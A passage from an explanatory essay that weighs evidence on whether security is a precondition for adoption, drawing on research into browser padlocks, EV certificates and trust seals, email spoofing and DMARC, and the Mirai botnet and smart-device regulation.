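Reactions to the terms were divided. Paulo Trezentos, who runs the alternative store Aptoide, told reporters that dropping the installation fee could make competition fairer. In *New EU App Store Terms to Comply With DMA*, Tsai (2026) liked the simpler terms but thought the EU had been tricked or had surrendered. Tsai also collected comments from Hacker News, a technology forum. One commenter argued that the law entitles developers to distribute iPhone apps without any contract with Apple. Another asked why people can run any software they like on a Mac but not on a phone.

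The Mac is a good test of Apple's argument. Apple checks Mac software from outside its store for malware and does not take a share of the sales, so it can run a security check without a commission. However, Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, testified in court in 2021 that the company considered the amount of malware on the Mac unacceptable. Apple has a commercial interest in that view, and people have bought Macs in large numbers for decades despite the malware.

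## Padlocks, green bars and trust seals

Apple and Google check apps for phone users. On the web, shoppers had to do much of the checking themselves, with the help of *security indicators*, signs such as a padlock that are meant to tell users whether a site is safe. A browser maker can hide an indicator without changing the protection behind it, so researchers can test the precondition claim by measuring how much people's behavior depends on seeing the protection.

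### What a certificate proves

A padlock in the address bar meant that the browser had an encrypted connection to the site and had checked its certificate. For an ordinary, or *domain-validated*, certificate, the certificate authority confirms only that the applicant controls the web address. A thief who registers www.paypa1.com, with the numeral 1 in place of the last letter, can get a genuine certificate for it. The browser then correctly shows a padlock while sending the customer's password over an encrypted connection to the thief.

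*Phishing* sites, which are fake copies of real sites that collect passwords and card numbers, adopted HTTPS along with everyone else. In 2019 the FBI warned the public not to trust a site just because it had a padlock. *It builds trust with the customers*, by the Google researchers von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark (2022), cites the security firm PhishLabs, which found certificates in 82.7% of phishing attacks in early 2021.

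An *extended validation* (EV) certificate also identifies the legal organization behind a web address. The authority checks that the organization is registered, which takes days or weeks and costs the applicant more. Internet Explorer 7, which Microsoft released in 2006, turned the address bar green for these sites and showed the organization's name. Other browsers later added similar displays.

*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) explains that, under the industry's rules, the main purpose of EV was to let browsers tell users which legal entity they were dealing with. Fighting phishing was a secondary purpose, and the rules did not guarantee that the entity was honest. The name could also confuse people, as when visitors to the budgeting site mint.com saw "Intuit Inc.", the company that owned it.

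### Selling visible assurance

Certificate companies had to persuade shops that EV was worth the extra money. They argued that nervous shoppers would buy more if they could see who ran a site, and that fake sites would stand out because they lacked the green bar. Comodo, a large certificate authority, told potential customers in a sales email that they could "activate the green address bar" by buying an EV certificate. In *Extended Validation Certificates are Dead*, the security writer Troy Hunt objected that this did not work in the world's most popular browser. He also compared the report behind the email's claims to fossil fuel research commissioned by an oil company.

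Other companies sold *trust seals*, logos telling shoppers that an outside organization has checked some part of a shop's business or guarantees its sales. Seals are almost as old as online shopping. In InternetNews' *Industry Players Assure E-Commerce Security* (1998), a MasterCard executive reassured shoppers that BBBOnLine, the internet arm of the Better Business Bureau, certified sites to protect them from fraudulent merchants.

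Sellers backed these products with surveys. DigiCert (2015), another certificate authority, claimed that people would not enter financial details on a site without a visible sign of security. In a survey it cited, 75% of participants agreed that seals affected their trust in a website, and 60% said they had abandoned a purchase because a trust logo was missing. Participants were reporting what they believed about themselves. To find out whether a seal raises sales, a shop would have to show it to a random half of its visitors and compare what the two groups bought.

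BuySafe claims that its seal earns shops an average return of 20 to 1. But the seal comes with a purchase guarantee, a lowest-price guarantee and identity theft protection, so any rise in sales after a shop joined could be due to the guarantees.

More recent survey figures give only modest support for the importance of trust badges. TrustedSite's *The State of Ecommerce Trust in 2026* (2026) reports that 40% of shoppers see a lack of badges or certifications as a possible sign of fraud. The same share said this of broken links, and 59% said it of spelling and grammar mistakes, which a shop can fix by proofreading.

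### Bank customers who logged in anyway

In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) studied what people did when security indicators disappeared. They recruited 67 customers of one bank from around Harvard University and asked them to look up details online, such as the date of their last statement. Of these, 28 used their own accounts and 39 played the role of a customer with a test account.

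The researchers made the login page look more suspicious in three steps. First they removed the padlock and the "https" from the browser. Next they removed a picture that each customer had chosen and the bank displayed at every login. The bank had repeatedly told customers not to log in without it. In its place the researchers put a notice that gave "maintanance" (misspelled) as the reason. Finally, they replaced the page with a full-screen warning that advised people to leave. The table leaves out participants whose actions the researchers could not confirm.

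| What changed | Entered a password, all participants | Entered a password, own account |
|---|---|---|
| Padlock and "https" removed | 63 of 63 | 27 of 27 |
| Customer's chosen picture missing | 58 of 60 | 23 of 25 |
| Full-page warning | 30 of 57 | 8 of 22 |

Nobody held back a password because the padlock was missing, though its absence was the only sign that the connection was unencrypted. Banks had introduced the pictures hoping to calm customers' fears and bring more of them online. The pictures may have made customers more confident, but they did little to protect them.

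The study has limits. Most participants were students, who may have felt safe on a university computer. Everyone saw the changes in the same order, so we can't tell from the results exactly how much better a warning works than a missing picture. The bank had also trained its customers to look for the picture, which may have distracted them from the padlock. Role-players took more risks than people using their own accounts, which is a reason to be careful with studies in which participants have nothing to lose.

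### Testing the green bar

In *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks* (2007), Jackson, Simon and colleagues tested whether EV helped people spot fake sites. They divided 27 people into three groups. One group saw the green bar after reading about it in Internet Explorer's help file, another saw it without any explanation, and a control group never saw it. All three groups first practised on the real PayPal and Bank of the West sites, then judged whether 12 sites were genuine.

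Some of the fakes had lookalike addresses, such as www.bankofthevvest.com, with two v's in place of the w. Others showed a picture of a browser window inside the web page, with a false address bar and a padlock that opened a false certificate. Across all groups, people judged the fake windows genuine 63% of the time. Lookalike addresses fooled them 48% of the time when the browser gave no warning.

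The green bar gave no significant protection against either attack. People who had read the help file were more likely to accept both real sites and fake ones. The file described the browser's phishing warnings as well as the green bar, and several readers assumed that any page without a warning was safe.

With roughly nine people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Hallam-Baker (2007) objected in *Interesting paper re EV certs and UIs* that the attack exposed a weakness in Internet Explorer's display, not in EV certificates themselves. Hallam-Baker worked for VeriSign, which sold certificates, but the distinction is fair. Staikos (2007) replied in the same discussion that, unless people examined every window closely, only a display each user could customize might defeat the fake windows.

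Thompson and colleagues at Google ran a far larger test. In January 2019 Chrome hid the company name from 1% of its users and continued to show it to another 1%, with millions of people in each group. Both groups still saw the padlock. The table gives the main results for pages with EV certificates.

| Behavior | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| EV pages as a share of all page visits | 6.18% | 6.18% |
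| Forms submitted per 100 EV page visits | 43.45 | 43.49 |
| Saved card details used when Chrome offered them | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Visits that ended with the user closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Site information panel opened | 0.25% | 0.02% |

People who weren't shown the name were just as willing to fill in forms and use their saved cards. Given the size of the sample, any fall in card use was probably no more than about one percentage point. The only clear difference was that people shown the name opened the panel behind it more often, perhaps because the name was a large target for accidental clicks.

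Among the 20 most visited EV sites, one had significantly fewer visits per user when Chrome hid the name (14.3 against 18.6). Four others had fewer visits, but each of those differences could be due to chance. Five falls in 20 comparisons is more than chance would usually produce, so the name may have mattered on some sites. But the researchers could not adjust these counts for how much each group browsed, and the overall share of visits going to EV pages was identical.

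The experiment removed the name from genuine sites that otherwise looked normal. It therefore simulates a perfect copy of a bank's site and can't show whether a missing name would help someone who already had doubts. But it is strong evidence that shoppers in 2019 would pay without seeing a company's legal name.

### A second Stripe, Inc

A user who did read the name could still be misled. The security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and obtained an EV certificate for it from Comodo, although the payment company Stripe is incorporated in Delaware. Bram.us' *Extended Validation Is Broken* (2018) reports that the process took him less than an hour and cost about $177. Willison's *Extended Validation is Broken* breaks this down into $100 for the company and $77 for the certificate, and notes that Safari at the time displayed "Stripe, Inc" in place of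 the web address. A criminal with such a certificate would therefore not have needed a convincing address to mislead Safari users.

Comodo revoked the certificate in March 2018, at least four months after issuing it. In Sectigo's *On Comodo CA’s Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate for Kentucky-based Stripe* (2018), the company called the revocation an error and apologized, because Carroll had not tried to deceive anyone. After another authority issued a certificate to Carroll's company, Hardeman (2018) complained to a Mozilla mailing list on web security. Ryan Sleevi replied that the certificate fully complied with the EV rules. The checks had worked as designed, but they showed only that a company of that name existed.

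DigiCert (2018) said its system flagged an application if another customer already held an EV certificate for an organization of the same name, and staff then contacted the existing holder. It conceded that the process was poorly defined and that the researchers could legitimately have obtained such certificates. Another researcher had obtained an EV certificate for a company called "Identity Verified".

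Browsers showed a country code beside the name, which could in theory distinguish two companies registered in different countries. Thompson and colleagues showed 1,242 people in the United States and Britain a login page for PayPal or HSBC, some with a code for Mexico, Russia or Brazil. The false codes did not significantly change how comfortable people felt about logging in. At most 8% of any group mentioned an odd code, and one American who noticed "MX" thought the page seemed legitimate anyway.

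People did not reliably read the web address either. The same researchers showed 1,180 Americans a Google login page at an address that belonged to tinyurl.com. When asked which website it was, 85% answered Google. Highlighting the true address in various ways did not significantly change how comfortable people felt about logging in.

### Seals on untrustworthy sites

A seal is informative only if honest sites carry it more often than dishonest ones. Companies that sell seals have a reason to be lenient, because only the sites they certify pay a fee. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared seals with safety ratings for about half a million popular websites. The ratings came from SiteAdvisor, a company that Edelman advised. Its software signed up to sites with a fresh email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the programs that sites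 offered to check them for spyware.

TRUSTe, the best-known seal company, had certified 924 of the sites, and 50 of them (5.4%) failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 2.5% of the sites without the seal. A shopper who knew these figures should have trusted a site less for carrying the seal.

BBBOnLine checked applicants more thoroughly, and only three of the 287 sites with its privacy seal failed. That is better than average, but the numbers are too small to be sure of the difference. BBBOnLine closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined. Its careful checking was slow, and TRUSTe's lighter approach attracted far more members.

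TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of these findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to change something before certification. SiteAdvisor was also measuring different things from TRUSTe, whose rules mainly concerned privacy policies and did not forbid a site from sending hundreds of emails. But shoppers who saw a general promise of trust were unlikely to know the difference. TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change its practices.

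Edelman's figures also suggest that the seal became less reliable over time. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 failed the later safety tests, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good name, and that less reputable sites could profit from it until shoppers noticed. The comparison is approximate because it relies on each site's later behavior, not its behavior at the time.

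### Signs that do raise sales

The best evidence that trust seals increase sales comes from experiments with real shoppers. *The value of third-party assurance seals in online retailing* (Özpolat, Gao and colleagues, 2013) analysed 9,098 visits to one online shop, where a seal company had randomly shown or hidden its seal. Visitors who saw the seal were more likely to buy. *Getting the Most out of Third Party Trust Seals* (Özpolat and Jank, 2015) extended the analysis to more than 250,000 transactions at 493 retailers. It found that seals helped most at small shops and with new shoppers, and that displaying more than two could reduce sales.

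A seal provider ran these experiments and supplied the data, so it had some control over which results reached researchers. Random assignment still makes the experiments far more convincing than surveys. The pattern is also plausible, since a stranger visiting an obscure shop has few other ways to judge whether to trust it. But one shop's extra sales could have been taken from other shops, and the experiments did not follow shoppers elsewhere, so they can't show that seals made online shopping as a whole grow.

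Brand recognition may matter more than the checks behind a seal, since few people could judge the technical differences. When the web-design researchers at Baymard asked people which seal made them feel safest while paying, about 36% of those with a preference chose Norton and 23% chose McAfee, both familiar names from antivirus software.

The padlock also affected what people said they would do. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues showed 1,880 people an unfamiliar online plant shop with a padlock, a different icon or no icon. In the padlock group, 44% mentioned the padlock, and 89% of those people said they would have continued with their order, compared with 69% of the rest of the group. In the group with no icon, 26% noticed that the padlock was missing, and 17% of those people would have continued, compared with 61% of the rest of the group.

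These figures imply that about 78% of the padlock group would have ordered, against about 50% of those who saw no icon. This large effect is the strongest evidence that a visible sign can matter to shoppers. However, the researchers had asked participants to imagine wondering whether the shop was safe, and nobody was spending real money. Schechter's bank customers, who were busy with other tasks, did not react to the missing padlock.

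Many people were also reassured for the wrong reason. Only 11% understood the padlock to mean just that the connection was secure, as Google intended. Just over half thought it meant that the site was safe for entering data, and 30% thought it meant that the site respected their privacy. When people who had missed the padlock opened a panel with more information about the site, 78% said they trusted the shop. But a dishonest shop with an ordinary certificate could have shown the same reassuring message about its connection.

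### Browser makers hide the signs

Apple's Safari stopped showing the company name in 2018 and colored the web address green instead. Chrome and Firefox moved the name out of the address bar in the autumn of 2019, to a panel that users had to open. In September 2023, Chrome replaced the padlock with an icon of two sliders, which suggests settings rather than safety.

Google had planned this change for years. In slides on their study, Thompson and colleagues set out the stages, from a padlock with the word "Secure" to a padlock alone to a bare address. They compared the options to a car's dashboard, which has a light to warn the driver of a fault but none to show that the engine is fine. Once most sites used HTTPS, it made more sense to label the sites that didn't. Online sales kept growing after these changes, but the changes came too late to affect the early growth of online shopping.

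### The case for showing identity

Identity checks can be useful even if most shoppers ignore them. A thief can register an ordinary web address without a verifiable name, but the holder of an EV certificate has a registered office, which gives a cheated customer or the police somewhere to start. Carroll's $100 company shows that this may do little against a determined criminal. A better display might also help more people. Thompson and colleagues describe an earlier study of 40 people in which a redesigned version was easier to understand, but the study did not test whether it stopped phishing.

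The European Union has sided with those who want browsers to show who owns a website. A 2024 revision of its electronic identity law, eIDAS, requires browsers to recognize *qualified website authentication certificates* and to display the owner's verified identity in a user-friendly way. The authorities that issue these certificates work under government supervision. Hundreds of security researchers warned in a 2023 open letter that the draft law could force browser makers to trust authorities they considered unsafe, and so help governments intercept traffic. The final law allows browser makers to take precautions against a particular certificate when they have well-founded security concerns about it.

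Under European payment rules, payment companies already present qualified certificates when they connect to a customer's bank, and the bank's software checks them automatically. This avoids the weakness that the experiments exposed, because it doesn't rely on people, who rarely check the identity.

### Perceived risk and actual risk

The invented shopper in the first section gains $4 from buying online, loses 50 cents to friction and fears a $300 loss that nobody would refund. If p, the perceived chance of that loss, is 1.3%, V is −$0.40 and the shopper doesn't buy. A badge that lowers p to 1% raises V to $0.50, so the shopper buys. But if the true chance of loss at that shop is 2%, the shopper loses $2.50 on average. A seal that dishonest sites can get easily may therefore increase both sales and losses.

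Jackson's experiment also included protection that required no such judgment. A yellow warning in Internet Explorer beside a lookalike address cut the share of people fooled from 48% to 11%. Nobody was fooled when the browser recognized a phishing page and blocked it, though participants knew they were looking for fakes. A browser like this reduces shoppers' risk whether or not they know why. Their confidence may grow more slowly than it would with a badge, because they have to notice over time that nothing has gone wrong.

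## Email and smart home devices, used widely without security

Shoppers who ignored the padlock still had an encrypted connection to a site with a certificate. Email users had less protection, because for most of email's history the system did not verify who had sent a message. Smart home devices, such as internet-connected cameras and doorbells, sold in the hundreds of millions while many used factory passwords that anyone could look up. Both email and smart home devices spread before anyone had fixed an obvious security problem, so they count against the claim that security is a precondition for adoption.

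### How anyone can forge a sender

Mail servers hand messages to each other using SMTP (Simple Mail Transfer Protocol), which dates from 1982. Delivering a message takes four steps:

1. The sending computer connects to the recipient's mail server and gives its own name.
2. It gives a return address, where the server should report a failed delivery.
3. It names the recipient.
4. It sends the message, starting with the lines people see at the top, such as "From" and "Subject".

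The sender chooses both the return address and the "From" line, and the two need not match. SMTP has no step in which the receiving server checks either. A thief can write as a company's boss just by putting the boss's address in the "From" line. The physics laboratory CERN warned its staff in *Computer Security* that anyone could write to them as Mickey Mouse, and that it could not block misused addresses without disrupting legitimate mail.

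The engineers who maintained the standard knew this. In *RFC 5321*, a revision of the standard, Klensin (2008) wrote that SMTP mail "inherently cannot be authenticated" in transit. Klensin called attempts to stop people from sending mail under other people's addresses "largely misguided", since an assistant may write on a manager's behalf. People who needed proof of the sender could sign the message itself with a program such as PGP, but few did. Klensin also warned that email would lose its universal reach if too many servers refused too much mail. According to the IETF's *SMTP* (2025), a draft of the next version, most of the early features remain unchanged.

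### Growth despite spam

Sending a million messages costs a spammer almost nothing, so spam can be profitable even if nearly everyone ignores it. The table shows rounded estimates of the number of email users, from the research firm Radicati, and estimates of spam as a share of all email, from the security company Kaspersky.

| Year | Email users worldwide | Spam as a share of email |
|---|---|---|
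| 2010 | 1.9 billion | 82% |
| 2015 | 2.6 billion | 55% |
| 2020 | 4.0 billion | 50% |
| 2023 | 4.4 billion | 46% |

In 2010 there were more than four spam messages for every genuine one, yet the number of email users more than doubled over the next 13 years. Many new users probably signed up because they had bought a smartphone or needed an address to open other accounts, so the growth doesn't show that spam was harmless. In 2003 the Pew Internet Project found that a quarter of American email users had cut back on email because of spam, which supports the milder claim that better security speeds adoption.

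Filtering did the most to keep email usable. A large provider sees the same message arrive for thousands of customers and learns from each one who marks it as spam. Kumaran, a Google manager, wrote in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (2023) that Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware and blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. At that rate, at most about 15 million a day get through to Gmail's more than 1.5 billion users, or about one per user every hundred days. These are Google's own figures, and they can't include spam that neither its software nor its users recognized.

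Filtering favors large providers, and they now handle a growing share of email. Berezin (2026), in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, analysed the public mail settings of the million most popular domains. In 2016, 44.6% of those that accepted email ran their own mail server. By July 2026 only 22.4% did, while Google and Microsoft together received the mail for 38.6%. One person who still runs a small server replied to Berezin that Google usually treated the server's mail as spam, and that Microsoft's Hotmail claimed to have it on a block list.

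### SPF, DKIM and DMARC

Email filters use a message's content and history to estimate whether it is unwanted. Engineers later added three standards that let a receiving server check the sender's domain, the part of the address after the @ sign. All three use records that the domain's owner publishes in the domain name system, the internet's public directory.

Under SPF (Sender Policy Framework), a domain's owner lists the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether the delivering computer is on the list. Under DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server signs the message, and the receiving server checks the signature with a public key from the owner's records. SPF checks the domain in the return address and DKIM checks the domain that signed the message, but neither domain has to match the one in the "From" line.

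Suppose a thief who owns thief.example wants to impersonate the boss of shop.example. The thief gives a return address at thief.example and sends the message from a server on that domain's list, so it passes SPF. The thief signs it with thief.example's key, so it also passes DKIM. The recipient sees only the "From" line, which reads boss@shop.example.

DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) closes this gap. The receiving server compares the domain in the "From" line with the domain that passed SPF or DKIM. Here they differ, so the message fails, and the server looks up the policy that shop.example's owner has published. Under *none*, the owner requests no action. Under *quarantine*, the server treats the message as suspicious, usually by putting it in the spam folder. Under *reject*, it refuses delivery. The owner can also ask for reports on who sends mail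 in the domain's name.

DMARC can't stop a thief who registers a lookalike domain such as sh0p.example, with a zero, and sets up its records correctly. It also doesn't help if the thief has broken into the boss's real mailbox.

A strict policy can cause trouble for the domain's owner too. If a firm has forgotten that its payroll company sends mail in its name, that mail will stop arriving. Strict policies also disrupt mailing lists, which forward members' messages from their own servers, often with changes that break the signature. When Yahoo adopted the *reject* policy in April 2014, other providers began refusing messages that Yahoo's users had sent to mailing lists. Klensin had warned of this kind of side effect six years earlier.

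These protections came late. The SPF specification was published in 2006, when about a billion people already used email, and DMARC followed in 2012. According to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026), DMARC joined the IETF's Standards Track only in May 2026. The new version lets domain owners set a policy for subdomains that don't exist, such as an invented refunds.shop.example.

### The 2024 rules for bulk senders

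At the start of 2018, only about 5% of the million most popular domains had a DMARC record. Domain owners had little reason to hurry, because a forged message mainly harms the recipient. Google and Yahoo gave them a reason to add a record by threatening not to deliver their mail without one.

From February 2024, anyone who sent 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses had to authenticate them, which included publishing a DMARC record. Commercial mail also had to offer one-click unsubscribing, and spam complaints had to stay below a set rate. Yahoo introduced similar rules, and Red Sift, an email security company, dates Microsoft's to May 2025. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Gmail tightened enforcement in November 2025, with temporary and permanent rejections.

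Google had already tried a milder rule in 2022, which required some form of authentication for all mail to Gmail, and Kumaran reported that unauthenticated messages then fell by 75%. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* repeats Google's figures for the 2024 rules, which show a further fall of 65%, or 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages that year. That is about 720 million a day, a twentieth of the number that Gmail's filters block. The two daily figures overlap and cover different periods, but they suggest that Gmail still relies mainly on filtering to stop unwanted mail.

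Three surveys from 2026 show how far domain owners have adopted DMARC: one by the security company EasyDMARC (2026), one by Berezin, and *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* by Chenard (2026). In the table, a domain enforces DMARC if its policy is *quarantine* or *reject*.

| Survey | Domains covered | Have a DMARC record | Enforce it, among those with a record | Enforce it, among all domains |
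|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyDMARC, March | 1.8 million | 52% | 44% | 23% |
| Berezin, July | 1 million | 46% | 47% | 22% |
| Chenard, August | 99,300 | 58% | 64% | 37% |

Chenard probably found more enforcement because that survey covered only the most popular domains. Berezin also counted a policy as enforced only if it applied to all failing mail. EasyDMARC and Chenard's firm, Palisade, both sell help with DMARC, so they gain from showing that many domains need it.

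The most common DMARC record in Berezin's data, identical on 58,064 domains, sets the policy to *none* and gives no address for reports, so it doesn't block forged mail or alert the owner to it. Berezin concluded that the 2024 rules led many owners to publish a record and stop there, because the rules required no more. The large providers could make firms adopt DMARC, but most firms did only what the providers demanded. The share of domains enforcing DMARC even fell by 0.44 percentage points in the 30 days before the July survey.

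### What email fraud still costs

In *business email compromise*, a thief poses as a boss or supplier, or takes over their mailbox, and asks for a payment. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts losses at $3.05 billion from 24,768 complaints, or about $123,000 each. Ordinary phishing and spoofing led to 191,561 complaints but $216 million in losses, or about $1,100 each. These totals leave out victims who never complained to the FBI, and they include thefts in which thieves used mailboxes they had taken over, which DMARC cannot prevent.

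Spread across the US population, $3.05 billion is about $9 a person each year, and few people would give up email to avoid that loss. The loss matters more to the firms that lost $123,000, but they could hardly have given up email either, because their customers and suppliers use it.

### Odlyzko's speed bumps

In *Providing Security With Insecure Systems* (2010), Andrew Odlyzko gives a general explanation for why people do well with systems like email. He imagines a Martian who arrives on Earth and concludes from the news that computer security is in crisis. The Martian would have concluded the same 10, 20 or 30 years earlier. Yet none of the giant disasters that experts predicted had happened, and the world economy had grown, partly thanks to these insecure systems.

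Odlyzko concluded that people cannot build secure systems and could not live with them anyway, because they want more flexibility than formal rules allow. Odlyzko's slides, *Cybersecurity and its limitations*, give the example of secretaries, who could no longer sign for their bosses if signatures were impossible to forge.

The slides also describe a puzzle psychologists use to test reasoning. People see four cards, each with a traveller's destination on one side and means of transport on the other, and choose which to turn over to check the rule that anyone going to New York takes the train. About 25% get it right. When the rule is that a child who has ice cream must wash the dishes, about 75% get it right, although the logic is the same. Odlyzko takes this as a reason to rely on the social judgment people are good at, instead of asking them to follow formal procedures.

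According to Odlyzko, society copes with insecure systems mainly by slowing things down. Online attacks are cheap, fast and far-reaching, so anything that adds delay or a physical step acts as a *speed bump*. For example, electronic voting with a paper record lets officials check the paper afterwards. Google's one-day wait before Android users can install an unverified developer's app works similarly.

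Limiting the damage also helps. Odlyzko recommended dividing systems into compartments and keeping logs that an intruder can't erase. Criminals make mistakes, and a large theft usually needs accomplices, such as money launderers, so there are more chances to catch them.

Another defence is to check the context of a transaction. In the 1980s, while cryptographers worked on digital signatures, businesses began accepting signatures by fax. Faxed signatures were easy to forge, but a single forgery could seldom do serious harm because a fax was usually one part of a deal that also involved meetings, phone calls and bank transfers. Firms did not use fax for the final versions of large contracts.

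Several weak checks can together stop more forgeries than one strong check. Suppose a forger faxes an order to a supplier. There is a 70% chance that the clerk finds it odd that the customer hasn't phoned, an 80% chance that the warehouse queries the new delivery address, and an 80% chance that the bookkeeper spots something wrong before the goods leave. The forger gets past all three 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.2% of the time. If the firm replaced these checks with a digital signature that stopped 98% of forgeries, 2% would get through.

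The calculation assumes that the checks are independent. A thief who has read a customer's email knows the usual order size, the names of the staff and how they write, and may get past every check at once. Business email compromise works this way, and it often moves money quickly. Calling a number the firm already had on file would be an effective way to slow the fraud down. The FBI can also do more to stop a fraudulent transfer when victims report it quickly.

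### Replies to Odlyzko

Odlyzko restated the argument in a 2019 essay, *Cybersecurity is not very important*. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Odlyzko accepted that a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" would surely come. But since solar storms and wars can also knock out networks, Odlyzko recommended investing in recovery, above all in backups that attackers can't easily corrupt. Measures that experts had recommended for decades would have stopped most damaging attacks. Odlyzko thought firms had not adopted them because security had "simply not been very important" to them.

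The interviewer objected that modern software is too tangled for anyone to verify, and that criminals sell the flaws they find in it. Odlyzko agreed that this was a risk, but said that tangled code also causes attackers to make mistakes. For example, Stuxnet, a virus that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, escaped from its target because of its makers' error. Odlyzko conceded that firms with large databases of personal information had underestimated the risk of theft. He also credited sandboxing with making software more reliable, so the "insecure" systems society lives with depend on a good deal of security work.

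Cipher's *Editor's Letter* (2019), from a newsletter for security researchers, was sympathetic and asked whether incremental progress was the best the field could do. In *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay*, Schneier (2019) agreed with Odlyzko about the past but worried about computers that can act in the physical world, where a failure could kill someone. One reader replied to Schneier that a few extreme events may cause most of the damage, so a record without them proves little. Another compared computer security to fire safety, where buyers can't judge a product and other people share the harm.

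Another objection is that a technology can spread while imposing large costs. In net.wars' *The Sutton effect*, the journalist Wendy Grossman describes research by Lina Alkarmi, Armin Sarabi and Mingyan Liu, who estimated that data breaches cost the people whose data leaked $7 billion in the United States in 2021, or nearly $300 per victim. In two of the three large breaches they studied, the company's settlement was less than their lowest estimate of the harm. They also found that the cost had fallen since 2008, and suggested that chip cards may have made stolen card data less useful.

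Customers rarely punish a company for a security failure. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world and cost the 500 largest US companies an estimated $5.4 billion, yet CrowdStrike kept almost all of its customers. More than 150 million records have leaked from American hospitals since 2010. Chitra Marti found that these hospitals rarely change their medical records software after a breach, although they do add security measures. Customers may therefore keep using a product because it is hard to leave, as well as because they are satisfied with it.

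### Default passwords and the Mirai attacks

Ross Anderson explained in his 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard* that systems often fail because the people who could protect them don't bear the losses. In an example he borrowed from the economist Hal Varian, someone might spend $100 on software to protect their own computer, but not even $1 to stop strangers from using the computer to attack Amazon or Microsoft. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an *externality*.

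Smart home devices confirmed the prediction 15 years later. To keep costs down, manufacturers often gave every unit of a model the same username and password, such as "admin" and "admin". Malware called Mirai exploited this in 2016:

1. An infected device contacted random internet addresses, looking for other devices that accepted remote logins.
2. When it found one, it tried factory usernames and passwords from a list of about 60 pairs.
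3. If a pair worked, it reported the address to a server, which installed Mirai on the new device.
4. The new device began searching too, and waited for instructions.
5. On command, all the infected devices sent traffic to one target until it could no longer respond to real visitors.

At its peak Mirai controlled about 600,000 devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and home routers. In September 2016 it attacked the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs. Akamai, which had protected the site for free, stopped because of the cost, and Google took over. On 21 October an attack on Dyn, a company that directed traffic for many large websites, made Twitter, Netflix and others hard to reach for much of the day.

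The cameras' owners noticed little. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, later estimated that the attack on Krebs used about $324,000 worth of electricity and bandwidth from some 24,000 devices, or $13.50 each. Owners with flat-rate internet would have paid less. Restarting a device removed the malware, but the malware soon returned unless the owner changed the password, which some models did not allow.

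Suppose making a camera secure adds $5 to its price, saves the buyer 50 cents of expected harm, and saves everyone else a total of $8. Society would gain $3.50, but a buyer who understands the figures will still choose the cheaper, insecure camera. Insecurity can even speed adoption here, because the lower price attracts more buyers.

Annual shipments of smart home devices grew from between 400 and 500 million in 2017 to nearly 900 million in 2021, then fell slightly in 2022, according to the research firm IDC. IDC's count includes televisions and streaming boxes, many of which Mirai could not have infected, so it overstates the growth in vulnerable devices. Still, it shows no sign that the attacks put buyers off.

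Buyers have also sometimes overlooked risks to themselves. In December 2019, news reports described strangers who had broken into Ring cameras and spoken to children through them, using passwords leaked from other websites. According to the data firm Jumpshot, Ring's online sales that month were nearly triple those of December 2018, though holiday shopping and a growing product line may have raised sales enough to hide some loss of confidence. Ring made a second login step compulsory in February 2020.

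### Who cleaned up

The internet has a weakness much like email's, because a computer can put a false return address on the packets it sends. An attacker can send small requests that appear to come from the victim, and the computers that answer them, called *reflectors*, overwhelm the victim with much larger replies. Network operators could block packets with false addresses, but Grossman reports that a 1998 effort to persuade them failed because the work is tedious and protects only other people's networks. Some operators also earn money from carrying the traffic.

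The researcher Richard Clayton then began posting a weekly list of the largest such attacks in a private forum for network engineers, so that they could trace the traffic. The attacks dropped noticeably. Clayton and Ben Collier credit professional ties among senior engineers, some of whom have known each other since the internet's early days. A small group with control over the network succeeded where an appeal to thousands of companies had failed. But these engineers could not have made people change the passwords on their cameras, so governments had a reason to act.

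### Labels and laws

Security labels could help careful buyers choose safer devices, and competition might then push manufacturers to improve. At an economics workshop in 2024, L Jean Camp presented a study of whether labels would get people to pay for security. According to Grossman, people did pay more, provided the label was simple. This is encouraging because buyers otherwise have almost no way to compare the security of products. But a label mainly appeals to buyers' concern for their own safety, so it may do little to prevent harm to strangers. Labels are also unreliable if the checks behind them are weak, as the trust seals on dishonest websites showed.

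Since 29 April 2024, Britain has required makers of consumer smart devices to give each device its own password or let the buyer set one. They must also publish a contact for people who discover flaws and state how long they will supply security updates, though the law sets no minimum period. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

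The European Union has gone further. Since August 2025, its rules for radio equipment have required internet-connected wireless devices to avoid harming networks, and many of them to protect personal data. The Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, requires manufacturers to sell products without known exploitable flaws and to supply security updates, normally for at least five years. The Act set a start date of September 2026 for the duty to report flaws that attackers are using, and December 2027 for most other requirements.

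The United States has no general federal security rule for consumer devices. Since 2020, a California law has required devices to come with unique passwords or make users choose their own. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission created the US Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary label for smart devices. UL Solutions, the company it had chosen to lead the programme, withdrew in December 2025 after the commission investigated its links to China.

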